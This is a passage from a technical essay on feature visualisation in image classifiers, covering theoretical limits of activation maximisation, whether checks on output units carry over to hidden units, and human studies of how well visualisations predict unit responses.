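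Methods based on diffusion models are likely to produce high scores for another reason, which is that their images look like photographs and so should activate the early and middle layers much as photographs do, whatever the target unit. Yet *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* argues that methods such as *DEXTER* inevitably lose information because they search for a text prompt instead of an image. If a unit responds to a texture that is hard to put into words, the image may omit that texture, and the network may still process the image as it would a photograph.

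Geirhos and colleagues say that passing their test is necessary but not sufficient. If a "cow" unit responds only to the grass in its training photographs, a realistic picture of a cow in a meadow would still pass, because the network processes it like the real photographs.

### What a maximum reveals about the rest of a function

*Don't trust your eyes* demonstrates that anyone who can alter a network can give it visualisations unrelated to its behaviour on natural images. The paper also includes theorems about why even a perfect search would reveal little about a unit. They treat the unit as a function f that assigns each image a number between 0 and 1. Feature visualisation provides at most the image with the highest value, the image with the lowest, and the two values themselves, f_max and f_min. Someone then uses this information to predict f(x) for a new image x.

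Proposition 1 describes a prediction that needs no pictures at all, which is to guess the midpoint every time:

|f(x) − (f_max + f_min)/2| ≤ (f_max − f_min)/2

If a unit's values range from 0 to 1, a guess of 0.5 is never wrong by more than 0.5. The pictures are informative in the theorems' sense only if they allow a guess with a smaller maximum error.

They usually do not. Suppose that an image has only one pixel, with a brightness x between 0 and 1, and consider two units:

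f₁(x) = max(0, 2x − 1)

f₂(x) = min(1, 2x)

| Brightness x | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₁(x) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| f₂(x) | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both units have their lowest value, 0, for a black pixel and their highest, 1, for a white one, so their visualisations can be identical. But for a mid-grey pixel, f₁ is 0 and f₂ is 1. Someone who knows only the extremes can't tell the units apart, so any prediction they make for mid-grey will be wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them.

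These functions reach their extremes at more than one brightness, since f₁ is 0 for everything darker than mid-grey. The example doesn't depend on this, because replacing the flat stretches with very slight slopes would make the extremes unique and leave the gap at mid-grey almost as large. An ordinary hidden unit can compute f₁ by doubling the brightness, subtracting 1 and replacing negative results with zero.

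Theorem 1 generalises the example. Take any function f in a given class and any rule for turning extremes into predictions. There is always another function in the same class that has the same extremes as f, but for which the rule is wrong by at least half the range on some image. This holds for neural networks, including those that minimise the expected loss on some set of data. It also holds for monotonic functions, which never change direction, and for functions made of straight pieces. Theorem 2 adds that the extremes do not even guarantee a correct answer to whether f(x) is closer to the maximum or the minimum. Only stronger assumptions about the function help:

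| What is known about the function | What its extremes guarantee |
|---|---|
| Nothing, or only that it is a neural network, monotonic or made of straight pieces | No better than guessing the midpoint |
| It is convex | The error can still reach a quarter of the range |
| Its steepness has a known limit | Depends on the limit |
| It is affine, with two or more inputs | Exact in some cases, no better than the midpoint in others |
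| It is affine, with one input | Exact prediction |
| It is constant | Exact prediction |

Convexity rules out f₂, because a convex function never rises above the straight line between two of its points. But both f₁ and the straight line f(x) = x remain possible. They differ by 0.5 at mid-grey, so any prediction there is wrong by at least 0.25 for one of them.

A limit on slope can help more. If a function of one pixel must rise from 0 to 1 and its slope cannot exceed 1, it must be the straight line, and prediction is exact. If the slope can be as high as 2, both f₁ and f₂ are possible again. The limit is useful only if it is close to the smallest slope that would take the function from its minimum to its maximum.

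An affine function is a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. With one input, its graph is a straight line, which two points determine. With two pixels, x₁ and x₂, two points may not determine the function. For example, x₁ and 1 − x₂ are both 0 when the first pixel is black and the second white, and both 1 when the colours are reversed. But when both pixels are white, x₁ is 1 and 1 − x₂ is 0. A unit that depends only on the first pixel would therefore have the same picture as one that depends only on the second.

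In this last case, a simple image prior could help. Geirhos and colleagues note that regularisation might make affine functions predictable. For example, maximising w·x + b with a penalty of λ‖x‖² gives x = w/(2λ), if this point lies within the allowed range. The picture is then a scaled copy of the weights, and pixels with zero weight are zero. But an output unit of a deep classifier is an affine function only of the layer directly before it, not of the pixels, so this result does not make its picture a reliable guide to other images.

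### How far the theorems apply to trained networks

The theorems concern guarantees, which makes them easy to overstate. Theorem 1 measures a prediction by its largest error, so a rule fails if it predicts even one image badly. The problem is more general in the one-pixel example, where f₁ and f₂ differ by 0.5 on average over all brightnesses. Geirhos and colleagues say they could prove the same results for other measures of error, but with constants that depend on the number of inputs. For images with more than 100,000 inputs, those constants could make the results much weaker.

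The theorems also show only that each function has a misleading counterpart, not that training is likely to produce it. The researchers point out that their counterexamples are simple functions that a network could easily learn. They leave open how often training produces such functions, because finding out would require a much better understanding of what networks learn from realistic data.

This matters for explaining why people can use feature visualisations to predict some units' responses better than chance. The researchers think this is consistent with their theorems, because a person's way of interpreting pictures may work for some functions but must then fail for others with the same extremes, and the person cannot know in advance which kind they have. The argument is correct for the set of all possible functions. But people's interpretations could still be right most of the time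 if training rarely produces the functions on which they fail. The theorems do not show how often training produces such functions, so this has to be tested empirically.

More pictures would not remove the problem either. Geirhos and colleagues explain that two simple functions can share the same five or ten local maxima and still behave very differently near them. The dataset images that most activate a unit have the same limitation. They are natural images, so they pass the activation test, but they also come only from the top of the unit's range. Someone who wants to know how the "bell pepper" unit responds to a half-hidden pepper needs to test it on such photographs.

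The researchers also tested whether units that behave more like affine functions are easier to understand, as the theory suggests. For 84 units of Inception-V1, they started activation maximisation from 20 highly activating photographs and measured the angle between successive gradients. An affine function has the same gradient everywhere, so its angles would all be zero. People tended to predict a unit's responses better when its angles were smaller at the start of the search (correlation −0.36, p = 0.001).

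The correlation weakened when the researchers included all 512 steps. A second measure, how far the search strayed from a straight line between its first and last images, had almost no correlation with people's scores (0.02). The researchers tried many path lengths, and the strongest result came from only the first few steps, so the p-value probably overstates the evidence. They call the finding preliminary and suggest testing it more directly by training networks to behave more linearly and measuring whether people then understand their units better.

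## The inference from output units to hidden units

Researchers test visualisation methods on output units mainly because they want to use them on hidden units. That step relies on an argument of roughly this form:

1. The method gives correct pictures for output units.
2. To the method, a hidden unit is the same kind of object as an output unit, namely a differentiable function of the input.
3. Anything that would make the method fail on hidden units would also make it fail on output units.

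If all three premises are true, people can trust the method's pictures of hidden units. The first premise is hard to establish, because a picture of the right class may still come largely from the image prior or activate the network differently from a photograph. The discussion below assumes that a method has passed a strict version of the check.

The second premise is largely correct. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) allow a unit to be any function that turns the network's input into a single number, which includes both output and hidden units. The search needs only such a function and its gradient. Zhu and Cangelosi use the same update rule for output units and hidden channels, changing only the value it increases.

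One small exception is that hidden units in networks such as CaffeNet replace negative results with zero, so a unit at zero for the starting image may have no gradient to follow. Researchers can avoid this by maximising the weighted sum before the replacement. They would notice the problem anyway, because the unit's value would stay at zero.

However, the second premise concerns only the search, while the third also has to cover the image prior, the settings and the person who interprets the picture. A single fault that affects hidden units but not output units would make the third premise false.

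### Concepts that nobody chose

People chose the category "bell pepper" before training began, so its output unit has a named role that corresponds to a visible object, whereas hidden units have no category chosen in advance. A hidden unit might respond to a curved orange edge with a dark area to its left, because detecting that pattern helps the network recognise several classes. Oikarinen and colleagues doubt that many hidden units have a single correct description in words. Some respond to several things, and others to graphical patterns that are hard to describe.

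A feature visualisation method might pull every search towards the nearest object with a name. This would do little harm on output units, because the right answer there is such an object. But for a hidden unit that detects curved orange edges, the method might draw a basketball. People would easily recognise the basketball, and the output-unit results would not have shown that the method could make this error.

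A hidden unit's picture also does not show how the unit affects the network's output. Oikarinen and colleagues distinguish this effect from how the input determines the unit's value, and they consider both equally important. The effect of an output unit is simple, since raising the "bell pepper" logit makes "bell pepper" more probable and every other class less probable. A hidden unit may raise some logits and lower others. For example, a picture could accurately show that a unit responds to curved orange edges without showing that its main effect is to lower the score for "banana".

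### Receptive fields, priors and settings

Suppose a hidden unit's receptive field is a window of 99 by 99 pixels in an image of 227 by 227, or 19% of the image. The other 81% does not affect the unit, so the gradient there is zero and the prior alone determines what appears. If the unit detects an eye, a learned generator may add a head, a body and a meadow.

Cropping the picture to the receptive field solves this problem for a unit at one position. It does not help when the search raises the activation of a whole channel, because the receptive fields of all the positions together cover the image. An output unit's receptive field is always the whole image, so a test on output units cannot reveal this problem.

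The prior can also be unsuitable inside the window. Nguyen and colleagues raised this possibility about their own generator in 2016. It was trained to reconstruct full-sized photographs, whereas the features of hidden units are often smaller, have different themes or do not resemble real objects.

In *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025) used a generator from the same 2016 family rather than a large modern one, such as a diffusion model. They were concerned that a stronger prior would produce photorealistic detail that units in early and middle layers are unlikely to encode. If they are right, the prior that gives the most recognisable pictures of output units may be one of the worst for early hidden units. A high score on the output-unit check would then count slightly against using the method on early hidden units.

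Settings chosen on output units may also be unsuitable for hidden units. Nguyen and colleagues chose their settings by the quality of the pictures, and they preferred codes for fully connected layers because codes for convolutional layers gave repeated fragments. Repeated fragments are a defect in a picture of a table lamp, but they may be correct in a picture for a hidden unit that responds to a repeating texture.

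### Several features in one unit

Output units can have several facets, as the "grocery store" unit does, so the check covers part of this problem. A researcher can look through the training photographs of the class and list the facets that the visualisations leave out. A hidden unit has no such set of photographs, and it may be polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things.

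Oikarinen and colleagues describe a popular model of such units, in which a unit is active whenever at least one of several concepts is present. Suppose 100 images activate a unit strongly, 60 containing bell peppers and the other 40 containing car wheels. The description "bell pepper" accounts for only 60 of the 100. A picture of a pepper would correctly show one concept that activates the unit, but it would omit the wheels.

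Repeating the search from different starting images may not reveal them either. If each run has a 90% chance of ending at a pepper, nine independent runs will all end there 39% of the time. Everyone expects nine pictures of peppers from the "bell pepper" output unit, but the same pictures from the hidden unit would look like strong evidence for the false conclusion that it responds only to peppers.

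An experiment by Nguyen and colleagues shows how this can happen. They searched for images that would activate two output units at once, and at first they added the two logits. One unit often dominated the search. In their example, if the "bell pepper" unit is easier to activate than the "candle" unit, the final image shows a pepper and no candles.

The sum of two logits is a function of the input, so it counts as a unit in the broad sense, and it is polysemantic with two known features. The method can draw a pepper for one logit and a candle for the other, but it often leaves one out when the target is their sum. This contradicts the third premise, because the fault appears only when the two features share a unit.

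The researchers solved the problem by subtracting a penalty for the difference between the two values:

a₁(G(y)) + a₂(G(y)) − λ‖y‖ − γ‖a₁(G(y)) − a₂(G(y))‖

Here G(y) is the image that the generator makes from the code y, a₁ and a₂ are the two logits, and γ sets the strength of the new penalty. An image with only a pepper now scores badly because a₁ is much higher than a₂. But computing this penalty requires the two separate logits. For an ordinary hidden unit, researchers have only the combined value and do not know what it combines.

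### One feature in several units

The training loss takes the score for "bell pepper" from one unit, so training has to combine all the evidence for that class in that unit's output. Hidden layers have no such constraint, so a feature there can be spread over many units.

As a simple example, let A be how curved an outline is and B how shiny a surface is, and suppose that two hidden units compute

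h₁ = A + B

h₂ = A − B

For an image with A = 3 and B = 1, the units have the values 4 and 2. Later layers can recover A and B separately, as (h₁ + h₂)/2 and (h₁ − h₂)/2. The picture for h₁ would show something curved and shiny, and the picture for h₂ something curved and matt. Both pictures would be correct, but a reader might conclude that the network has one detector for shiny curved things and another for matt ones, rather than separate information about outline and shine.

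A search that maximised h₁ + h₂ could find the outline alone, but the researcher would first have to know which units to combine. Zhu and Cangelosi acknowledge that activation maximisation studies units in isolation, and call the way units combine a largely unexplored area. Testing the method on output units does not reveal this problem, because the method works as intended and the error is in assuming that each hidden unit stands for one feature. Training makes that assumption roughly true only in the last layer.

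### Strange features and failed searches

When the 2016 method drew only part of a school bus, Nguyen and colleagues could split the class and train a new network to check whether the search had failed. They could not have done this for a hidden unit, because it has no labelled class to split. If a hidden unit's picture shows a patch of fur, the unit may detect fur, or the search may have failed to draw the rest of a dog.

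Zhu and Cangelosi's pictures of channels in the later layers of MobileNet, a small image classifier, include symmetrical and radial shapes, which they describe as suggestive of flowers or faces. If these channels were output units, their labels would show which description was right.

Many of their pictures for middle and later layers also repeat a pattern across the image, which they suggest may help the network recognise things in different poses and sizes. The search method provides a simpler explanation. If it maximises a channel's average activation over all positions, repeating the pattern everywhere raises that average. The repetition would then appear whether or not it helped with recognition.

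MobileNet's picture for the "ladybug" output unit contains several ladybugs. A reader who knows the label can ignore the repetition and see that the picture shows the right insect. A hidden channel has no such label, so the reader can't tell whether repetition is part of the feature. A test that could help is to show the network one copy of the pattern on a plain background, then several copies, and compare the channel's value at the same position. If the value hardly changes, the other copies are probably a product of the search that generated the picture.

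### Hidden units in the 2016 study

Nguyen and colleagues tested their generator on hidden units at every layer of CaffeNet. They compared the pictures with those from multifaceted feature visualisation, which had used the same network with hand-designed priors. The two methods often gave the same answer about what a unit had learned to detect. The generator produced more realistic colours and textures without starting from averages of real photographs.

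This agreement is useful evidence, because a shape that appears with both a learned and a hand-designed prior is less likely to be an artefact of either prior. But both methods maximise the same unit's value, so for a polysemantic unit, both might find the feature that is easiest to reach and miss the others. The researchers judged agreement by eye and did not report how many units they compared or how often the methods disagreed.

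They reported one clear exception, the generator's poor drawings of human and animal faces, and pointed to examples in the fourth, fifth and sixth layers. Presumably they could recognise the failure because the other method's pictures of the same units showed faces more clearly.

No output unit would have revealed this problem directly, because ImageNet has no class for faces. The dog classes gave at most a hint, because the researchers attributed the pictures that showed only fur to variety in the training photographs. The method therefore produced excellent pictures of output units but was weak on one of the best-known kinds of hidden unit.

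One conference reviewer of the paper by Nguyen and colleagues was less impressed by the comparison as a whole, finding the pictures for intermediate layers "equally uninterpretable" under both methods. The reviewer considered understanding these layers a major goal of such techniques and saw no evidence that the paper had made progress on it. The same reviewer was amazed by the overall quality of the synthetic images and thought the paper was good.

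The reviewer called this judgement very subjective and listed it among the minor concerns, so it is weak evidence on its own. The researchers' claim that the new pictures made hidden units easier to understand also rested on visual impressions. The two views are partly compatible, since two methods can agree on a shape that nobody can name. More realistic colour and texture may make a picture more attractive without making it easier to interpret. A blind test could have distinguished attractiveness from interpretability, for example by asking people to predict from each picture which new photographs would activate the unit.

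### Recent studies of both kinds of unit

Tausani and colleagues introduced a method called Stretch-and-Squeeze. It starts with an image that strongly activates a unit, then searches for images that differ as much as possible from the first but activate the unit to a similar degree. It can measure the difference in pixels or in the values of a chosen layer. The search uses an evolutionary algorithm to change the image generator's input code, so it needs no gradients.

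They ran most of their experiments on output units of ResNet50 because these units have known categories. They also tested 50 hidden units from a middle convolutional layer and 50 from a late one, running the search ten times for each unit. A run could stop early once at least 90% of its current images activated the unit as strongly as the most activating of about 1.2 million ImageNet photographs. The table gives the share of runs that reached this point when the search maximised the difference in pixels. One of the two networks had standard training, and the other had adversarial training, which makes a network resistant to small input changes designed to fool it.

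| Target units | Standard ResNet50 | Adversarially trained ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|
| Output units | 13% | 37% |
| Hidden units, middle layer | 67% | 88% |
| Hidden units, late layer | 27% | 89% |

The search reached its target more often on hidden units than on output units, which supports the second premise. The comparison is not quite even, because the best photograph sets a different standard for each unit. That standard may be especially high for output units, because training raises each one's value on photographs of its class. Still, these figures give no evidence that hidden units are harder to activate.

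The evidence on whether the pictures were correct differs greatly between output units and hidden units. For output units, 25 people saw each image for a twentieth of a second and chose from 12 categories. They categorised the most strongly activating images for the adversarially trained network about as accurately as real photographs, but did much worse on those for the standard network. Tausani and colleagues did not run this test on hidden units, and they note that the selectivity of these units is not known in advance. Instead, they judged by eye that the pictures isolated each unit's core features from irrelevant context.

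The interpretations of the hidden units have some support. The search rewards any change to the image that keeps the unit active, so a region that stays the same in all ten runs is probably necessary to activate it. But some regions may also stay the same because the generator cannot easily change them, and no independent knowledge of the hidden units was available to rule this out.

Another of their experiments is relevant to features spread over many units. When the search measured differences in the middle layer, the researchers replaced the layer's 200,704 values with a random 1,000, or even 100, and obtained similar images. They suggest that networks hold much of their information redundantly, which would be a problem for any method that interprets one unit at a time. The experiment is only weak evidence of redundancy, because a random sample can estimate the distance between two images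 well even if no feature is redundant, and many values in a convolutional layer come from the same channel at different positions.

Zhu and Cangelosi's study closely follows the three-premise argument. They visualised output units of three convolutional networks and a vision transformer, and obtained red and black spots for "ladybug", orange and black wings for "monarch butterfly" and yellow-green clusters for "pineapple". They then ran the same method on hidden channels and described the results, from edges in early layers to fur and eyes in later ones. These descriptions are plausible and agree with what other researchers have reported about convolutional networks, but no test in the study could have shown that a particular description was wrong.

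Their results for the transformer are harder to accept. Its output-unit pictures were more abstract and had no clear boundaries, which the researchers attribute to the way transformers combine information from the whole image. Elsewhere they say that the search is harder in large models, where gradients tend to be less informative. Either explanation could be right, even though the units' classes are known. The researchers still interpret pictures from the transformer's first five layers as signs of emerging relationships between parts of the image. If the search helped make the output pictures unclear, it may also have distorted the pictures from these early layers.

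A direct test of the third premise would rank many methods on output units and on hidden units, and check whether the rankings match. The option test by Görgün and colleagues compared only three methods, and VITAL came first, MACO second and Fourier third on both kinds of unit. Two rankings of three methods would match by chance one time in six. The test was also very small, and VITAL uses a different procedure for each kind of unit.

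### When results carry over

Oikarinen and colleagues faced a similar inference in their work on text descriptions. Suppose that someone describes a unit as a detector of bell peppers. To score the description, researchers compare the unit's values over a set of images with labels that mark which images contain peppers. Many formulas for this comparison exist, and the paper tests 18 of them in two ways:

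- In the missing labels test, the researchers remove the label from a random half of the pepper images.
- In the extra labels test, they add the label to random other images until twice as many images have it.

Both changes make the labels worse, so a reliable formula should give a lower score. The researchers ran both tests on real units and on simulated ones that match a concept perfectly. They count a formula as passing if its score falls for more than 90% of units every time. Averaged over eight sets of real units from image and language models, six formulas gave lower scores for more than 90% of units in both tests. Five of the six, including ordinary correlation, also passed this threshold on the simulated units.

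For one of the models, a ResNet-18 trained to classify scenes, the paper reports results for 365 output units and 512 hidden units. When the 90% threshold is applied to each layer separately, 13 of the 18 formulas either pass in both layers or fail in both. One that differs is intersection over union, which divides the number of images that both activate the unit and have the label by the number that do at least one of these. With missing labels, its score fell for 99.8% of the hidden units but only 56.8% of the output units. This may be because the researchers tuned the level at which an output unit counted as active, but always used the top 0.5% of images for hidden units.

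The hidden units had no known concepts, so for each one the researchers took the class or broader category whose labels overlapped most with the unit's activity and treated it as correct. This is reasonable for testing only whether worse labels lower the score, but it would be circular for testing whether the description was right.

Oikarinen and colleagues are quite confident that these results hold generally. Besides the similar averages, they show mathematically that most of the failing formulas fail because they work poorly for concepts present in very few images. This reasoning does not depend on which layer a unit is in.

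They are more cautious about their ranking of the formulas by how reliably each scores the right description above wrong ones. The ranking requires units with known concepts, so they used output units and others trained to detect named concepts. They warn that output units may be "systematically different" from hidden ones and that readers should not rely too heavily on the ranking.

Similarly, if researchers know why a feature visualisation method fails, and the cause does not depend on the layer, they can expect the method to fail on hidden units too. For example, a search without a prior can activate any deep unit through many tiny pixel changes, so a method that produces high-frequency noise for the "bell pepper" output unit will probably produce it for hidden units. Programming errors and badly chosen step sizes are also likely to affect both kinds of unit. The third premise holds for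 these faults, which the output-unit check is good at finding, but not for faults that arise from small receptive fields, mixed features or a prior that favours whole objects.

### What a pass or a failure adds

Some invented numbers show how much this weakens the inference. Suppose that a researcher initially gives a method a 0.5 probability of working on hidden units. If it does work there, it has a 0.95 chance of passing the check on output units. If it doesn't, it may still pass because its faults affect only hidden units, and the chance of this is 0.6. After a pass, the probability that the method works on hidden units is

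(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.61

After a failure, it is

(0.5 × 0.05) / (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.11

A pass raises the probability by 0.11, while a failure lowers it by 0.39. The size of this asymmetry depends mostly on how often a method that does not work on hidden units would pass anyway:

| Chance of passing if the method does not work on hidden units | Probability that it works after a pass | Probability that it works after a failure |
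|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.83 | 0.06 |
| 0.6 | 0.61 | 0.11 |
| 0.9 | 0.51 | 0.33 |

The third premise amounts to assuming that this chance is 0, which would make a pass conclusive. For the imaginary generator that can draw only textbook examples, the chance is close to 1, so a pass would provide almost no evidence.

The other assumption, that a method which works on hidden units nearly always passes the test on output units, is doubtful for methods designed for early layers. A prior that suits small textures may produce poor images of whole objects. If a method that works on hidden units had only a 0.7 chance of passing, a failure would lower the probability that it works there to 0.43 instead of 0.11. Failing on "table lamp" is therefore much stronger evidence against a method designed for late layers than against one designed for textures.

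Repeating the check on a second network would raise the probability from 0.61 to 0.71 if the two results were independent, but they usually are not, because a prior that produces good images of peppers for one classifier is likely to do so for another. A harder check is more useful, such as one using output units trained on colour-swapped photographs, which are difficult for a method that relies on its prior to supply familiar objects. If this reduced the chance of an unsound method passing from 0.6 to 0.2 without making sound methods fail more often, a single pass would raise the probability to 0.83. But colour-swapped classes still contain whole objects, so this check would not detect a method that fails only on small or mixed features.

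## Substitute references for hidden units

To find faults that affect only hidden units, researchers need something to compare a hidden unit's picture with. Hidden units have no assigned class, but several other references can partly replace one, starting with the unit's own weights.

### First-layer units

In the first layer, the correct picture follows directly from the weights. A first-layer unit computes w · x + b, where x is the part of the image inside its window, w is its set of weights and b is a constant, and then replaces a negative result with zero. Suppose the search may use any patch x whose norm ‖x‖, the square root of the sum of its squared values, equals r. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

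w · x ≤ ‖w‖ ‖x‖ = r‖w‖

with equality only when x is a positive multiple of w. The best patch is therefore the weights themselves, rescaled:

x* = r w / ‖w‖

For a unit with two inputs, w = (3, 4), b = 0 and r = 1, the norm of w is 5. The best input is (0.6, 0.8), which gives a response of 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5. The constant b shifts every response equally, so it does not change which input is best.

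If a visualisation method returned (0.8, 0.6) instead, the response would be 4.8, or 96% of the maximum. The same comparison works for CaffeNet, whose first-layer windows are 11 by 11 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 363 numbers in total. The comparison needs no human judgement, and because the right answer is known, any error must come from the method.

The right answer depends on which images the search may use. If each of the two values can range freely from −1 to 1, the best input is (1, 1), with a response of 7, and the picture no longer shows that one weight is larger than the other. Similarly, a smoothness penalty would weaken the fine stripes that some first-layer units respond to. The first layer is therefore a good place to measure how much an image prior distorts a picture, though the search is hardly necessary for interpreting the layer's units. Zimmermann, Klein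 and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, left the first convolutional layers out of their experiments because researchers can inspect those weights directly.

The formula already fails in the second layer. A second-layer unit adds up the values of first-layer units, each of which is zero for some images. While the same first-layer units stay above zero, the second-layer unit is a weighted sum of pixels, but the weights change whenever a first-layer unit switches on or off. With 20 first-layer units, there are up to 2²⁰, or about a million, combinations of units that are on and off.

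Researchers can check feature visualisations against a reference at both ends of the network. For a first-layer unit, the reference is its weights, which determine its response to every image, though the pattern it responds to may have no name. For an output unit, it is the class label, but nobody knows in advance which features the unit uses. The units in between have neither a simple formula nor a label.

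### Regions that people have labelled

In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (2014), Zhou, Khosla and colleagues used real images to label hidden units. Their network classified scenes and never received labels for objects, but some of its hidden units came to detect objects, presumably because objects help to identify a scene. To find out what a unit responded to, they slid a small covering patch across a photograph and recorded how far the unit's value fell at each position. They combined these drops to find the region the unit depended on. People then described what the regions from several photographs had in common.

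In 2016, Nguyen and colleagues compared their generated pictures with these descriptions. For each unit they used from the fifth layer of the AlexNet trained on scenes, they placed two of the marked photographs next to two generated pictures. They report that both kinds of picture led to the same conclusion about what the unit detects. For unit 106, people had described television screens, while the generated pictures also showed people on television, which Nguyen and colleagues regard as additional information about the unit.

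The agreement has some value, because the descriptions came from photographs and the pictures did not. But the researchers judged it by eye and gave no score. A stricter test would show people one generated picture and the descriptions of 20 units, and ask which description matches it. Guessing would be right 5% of the time.

Unit 106 is also an example of this reference's limits. A description of television screens supports the screen in the picture, but it doesn't show whether the unit also responds to the people. The generator may have added them, as with the grass around the lawn mower. Researchers could test this by measuring the unit's value for a switched-off television, a television showing a person, and the same person without a television.

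Marking the right region is harder in transformers, which combine information from the whole image. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, studied features that a sparse autoencoder extracts from CLIP's image model. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that rewrites a layer's values as a longer list of features, few of which are active at once. Researchers usually interpret such a feature by looking at the image patches where it is most active, but those patches often only accompany whatever activates it. Han and colleagues used attribution to find the patches that drive the feature. One feature seemed to detect open mouths, but it also needed the eyes and nose of a roaring face. Inserting the patches found by attribution into images restored the feature's activation better than inserting the most active patches did.

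The covering patch used by Zhou and colleagues is less open to this objection because it measures the effect of hiding part of the image. It can still miss a cause that appears twice. If either of two eyes is enough to activate a unit, covering one of them will have little effect.

Some recent work still relies on an informal comparison with real images. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* examines a feature of a diffusion model at three time steps of image generation. At two of the steps, searches from various random starts produced pictures of a human figure, and the dataset images that activated the feature also showed human figures, in many artistic styles. At the third step, the pictures were plain and resembled the search's starting image. The feature's value reached only 1.8 there, compared with 6.7 at the best step, so the plain pictures are more likely to reflect failed searches than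 a feature that responds to plain images.

### Concept labels from Network Dissection

Describing every unit by hand takes a lot of work, and people may describe the same unit in different words. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, automated the labelling with Broden, a collection of images in which people had marked the location of more than a thousand concepts, including objects, parts, materials and colours. For each channel, the method works as follows:

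1. Run all the images through the network and record the channel's value at every position.
2. Find the level that these values exceed at only 0.5% of positions.
3. Enlarge each map of values to the size of the image and mark the area above that level.
4. For each concept, compute the intersection over union (IoU) of the channel's marks and the concept, this time from areas instead of numbers of images.
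5. Give the channel the concept with the highest score, provided that the score is above 0.04.

The threshold of 0.04 is low. If the channel's marks and the concept cover equally large areas, an overlap of about 8% of each area is enough to reach it. A score of 0.04 is still well above chance if each covers 0.5% of all positions at random, because the expected overlap would then be only 0.5% of each area. Bau and colleagues say that other thresholds changed the number of labelled units but not the ranking of the networks.

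The researchers checked the labels using an AlexNet trained on scenes. People saw 15 images with the most activating regions highlighted and decided whether a phrase described most of them. The researchers first kept only the units for which people agreed with the descriptions from an earlier study by Zhou and colleagues. For these units, the table compares how often people accepted the automatic label with how often a second group accepted the human description.

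| Layer | Units kept | Human description accepted | Automatic label accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| conv2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| conv3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| conv4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| conv5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

The labels are worst in the first layer, where Broden has too few colours and textures to match what the units respond to. This matters little because the weights provide a better reference there. The middle layers are a bigger problem, since people rejected over 40% of the automatic labels and there is no formula to use instead. The table also leaves out 494 of the 1,376 units (36%) because people did not accept even the human description. A reference that covers only units with a clear description omits the units whose pictures are hardest to interpret.

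A picture that disagrees with its unit's label may still be right. People labelled one conv4 unit "windows" where the automatic label was "chequered", and another "horizontal lines" where it was "crosswalk". If a method drew a grid of dark squares for the "windows" unit, the picture would fit either label and might be better evidence than both. Bau and colleagues also acknowledge that a unit can't score well for a concept missing from Broden. A detector of curved orange edges would get no label, or the label of some object that often has such edges.

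*Network Dissection* does not use its labels to judge generated pictures. A researcher could do so by asking people or CLIP which of the concepts a picture shows, much as in the output-unit check. The result would depend on both the label and the recognition of the picture, and both are uncertain. Oikarinen and colleagues also found in their 2025 tests that IoU, among other formulas, behaved differently on hidden and output units.

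*Network Dissection* also tested whether single units match concepts better than random mixtures of units do. The experiment replaced the 256 values at each position of conv5 with 256 random mixtures of them, using a rotation that the next layer could undo exactly, so the network could classify scenes just as well as before. The number of different concepts matched by at least one of the 256 values fell by 80%. Individual units therefore match concepts much more often than random mixtures do, which is some support for visualising one unit at a time. However, a score just above 0.04 is enough to count as a match, so the same concept may also be spread over other units.

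*Do CNNs Internally Represent Real and Fake Images Differently?* (2026) tested concept labels on 64 hidden units in a late layer of an image classifier. The labels for 25 units met the study's 80% activation threshold, and 24 of those units also responded significantly more to images of the labelled concept than to other images. Images generated with Stable Diffusion activated the relevant units less than photographs did. In one version of the experiment, the photograph activated more units than its generated counterpart in 68.1% of pairs.

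That result matters for methods with a diffusion prior because a person can recognise the right concept in an image that still activates the unit less than a photograph does. Nobody had optimised these images to activate the units, so a search might remove the difference, but it might do so by adding something that photographs of the concept don't contain.

### Predicting a unit's response to photographs

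If a picture shows what a hidden unit responds to, people who have seen it should be able to predict which of two new photographs activates the unit more. Researchers can check these predictions by measuring the unit's value for each photograph, so nobody has to put the unit's role into words, as labels require.

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) ran this test on channels throughout Inception-V1. In each trial, a participant saw nine images that strongly activated the channel and nine that activated it as little as possible. In one condition the images were generated with the method from *Feature Visualization*, and in another they were photographs. The participant then chose which of two new photographs strongly activated the channel, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

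People chose correctly in 82% of trials with generated pictures and 92% with a few photographs from the dataset. Without any images to learn from, they were close to chance, so the generated pictures did help. With photographs, people were also more confident, and their correct answers took 3.7 seconds less on average.

This experiment had only ten participants. In a second experiment with 23 people, the same setup gave 72% for generated pictures and 91% for photographs, so the estimate for generated pictures is much less stable. With one strongly activating image instead of 18, people scored about 64% with a generated picture and 73% with a photograph. Practical experience with neural networks made no significant difference, and neither did replacing randomly chosen channels with ones the researchers had picked because their pictures looked easy to interpret.

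Borowski and colleagues compare generated pictures with photographs using questions about photographs. This may seem unfair to the generated pictures, but they argue that it is the right test because researchers mostly want to know how units respond to natural images. I think the result shows only which images help people predict a unit's responses to photographs, not its responses to unusual images.

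Photographs have a weakness of their own as explanations, which is that things appearing together in them are hard to separate. If dogs' eyes usually come with dogs' faces, nine photographs of dogs won't show whether a unit needs the eye or the whole face. A generated picture is supposed to isolate the cause, as in the argument about the lawn mower and the grass. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested this claim as follows:

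1. Choose a photograph that strongly activates a channel of Inception-V1.
2. Cover a square of 90 by 90 pixels with its average colour, and measure the channel's value for every possible position of the square.
3. Keep two copies, one with the square where it lowers the value most and one where it leaves the value highest.
4. Show a participant nine reference images for the channel, and ask which of the two copies activates it more.

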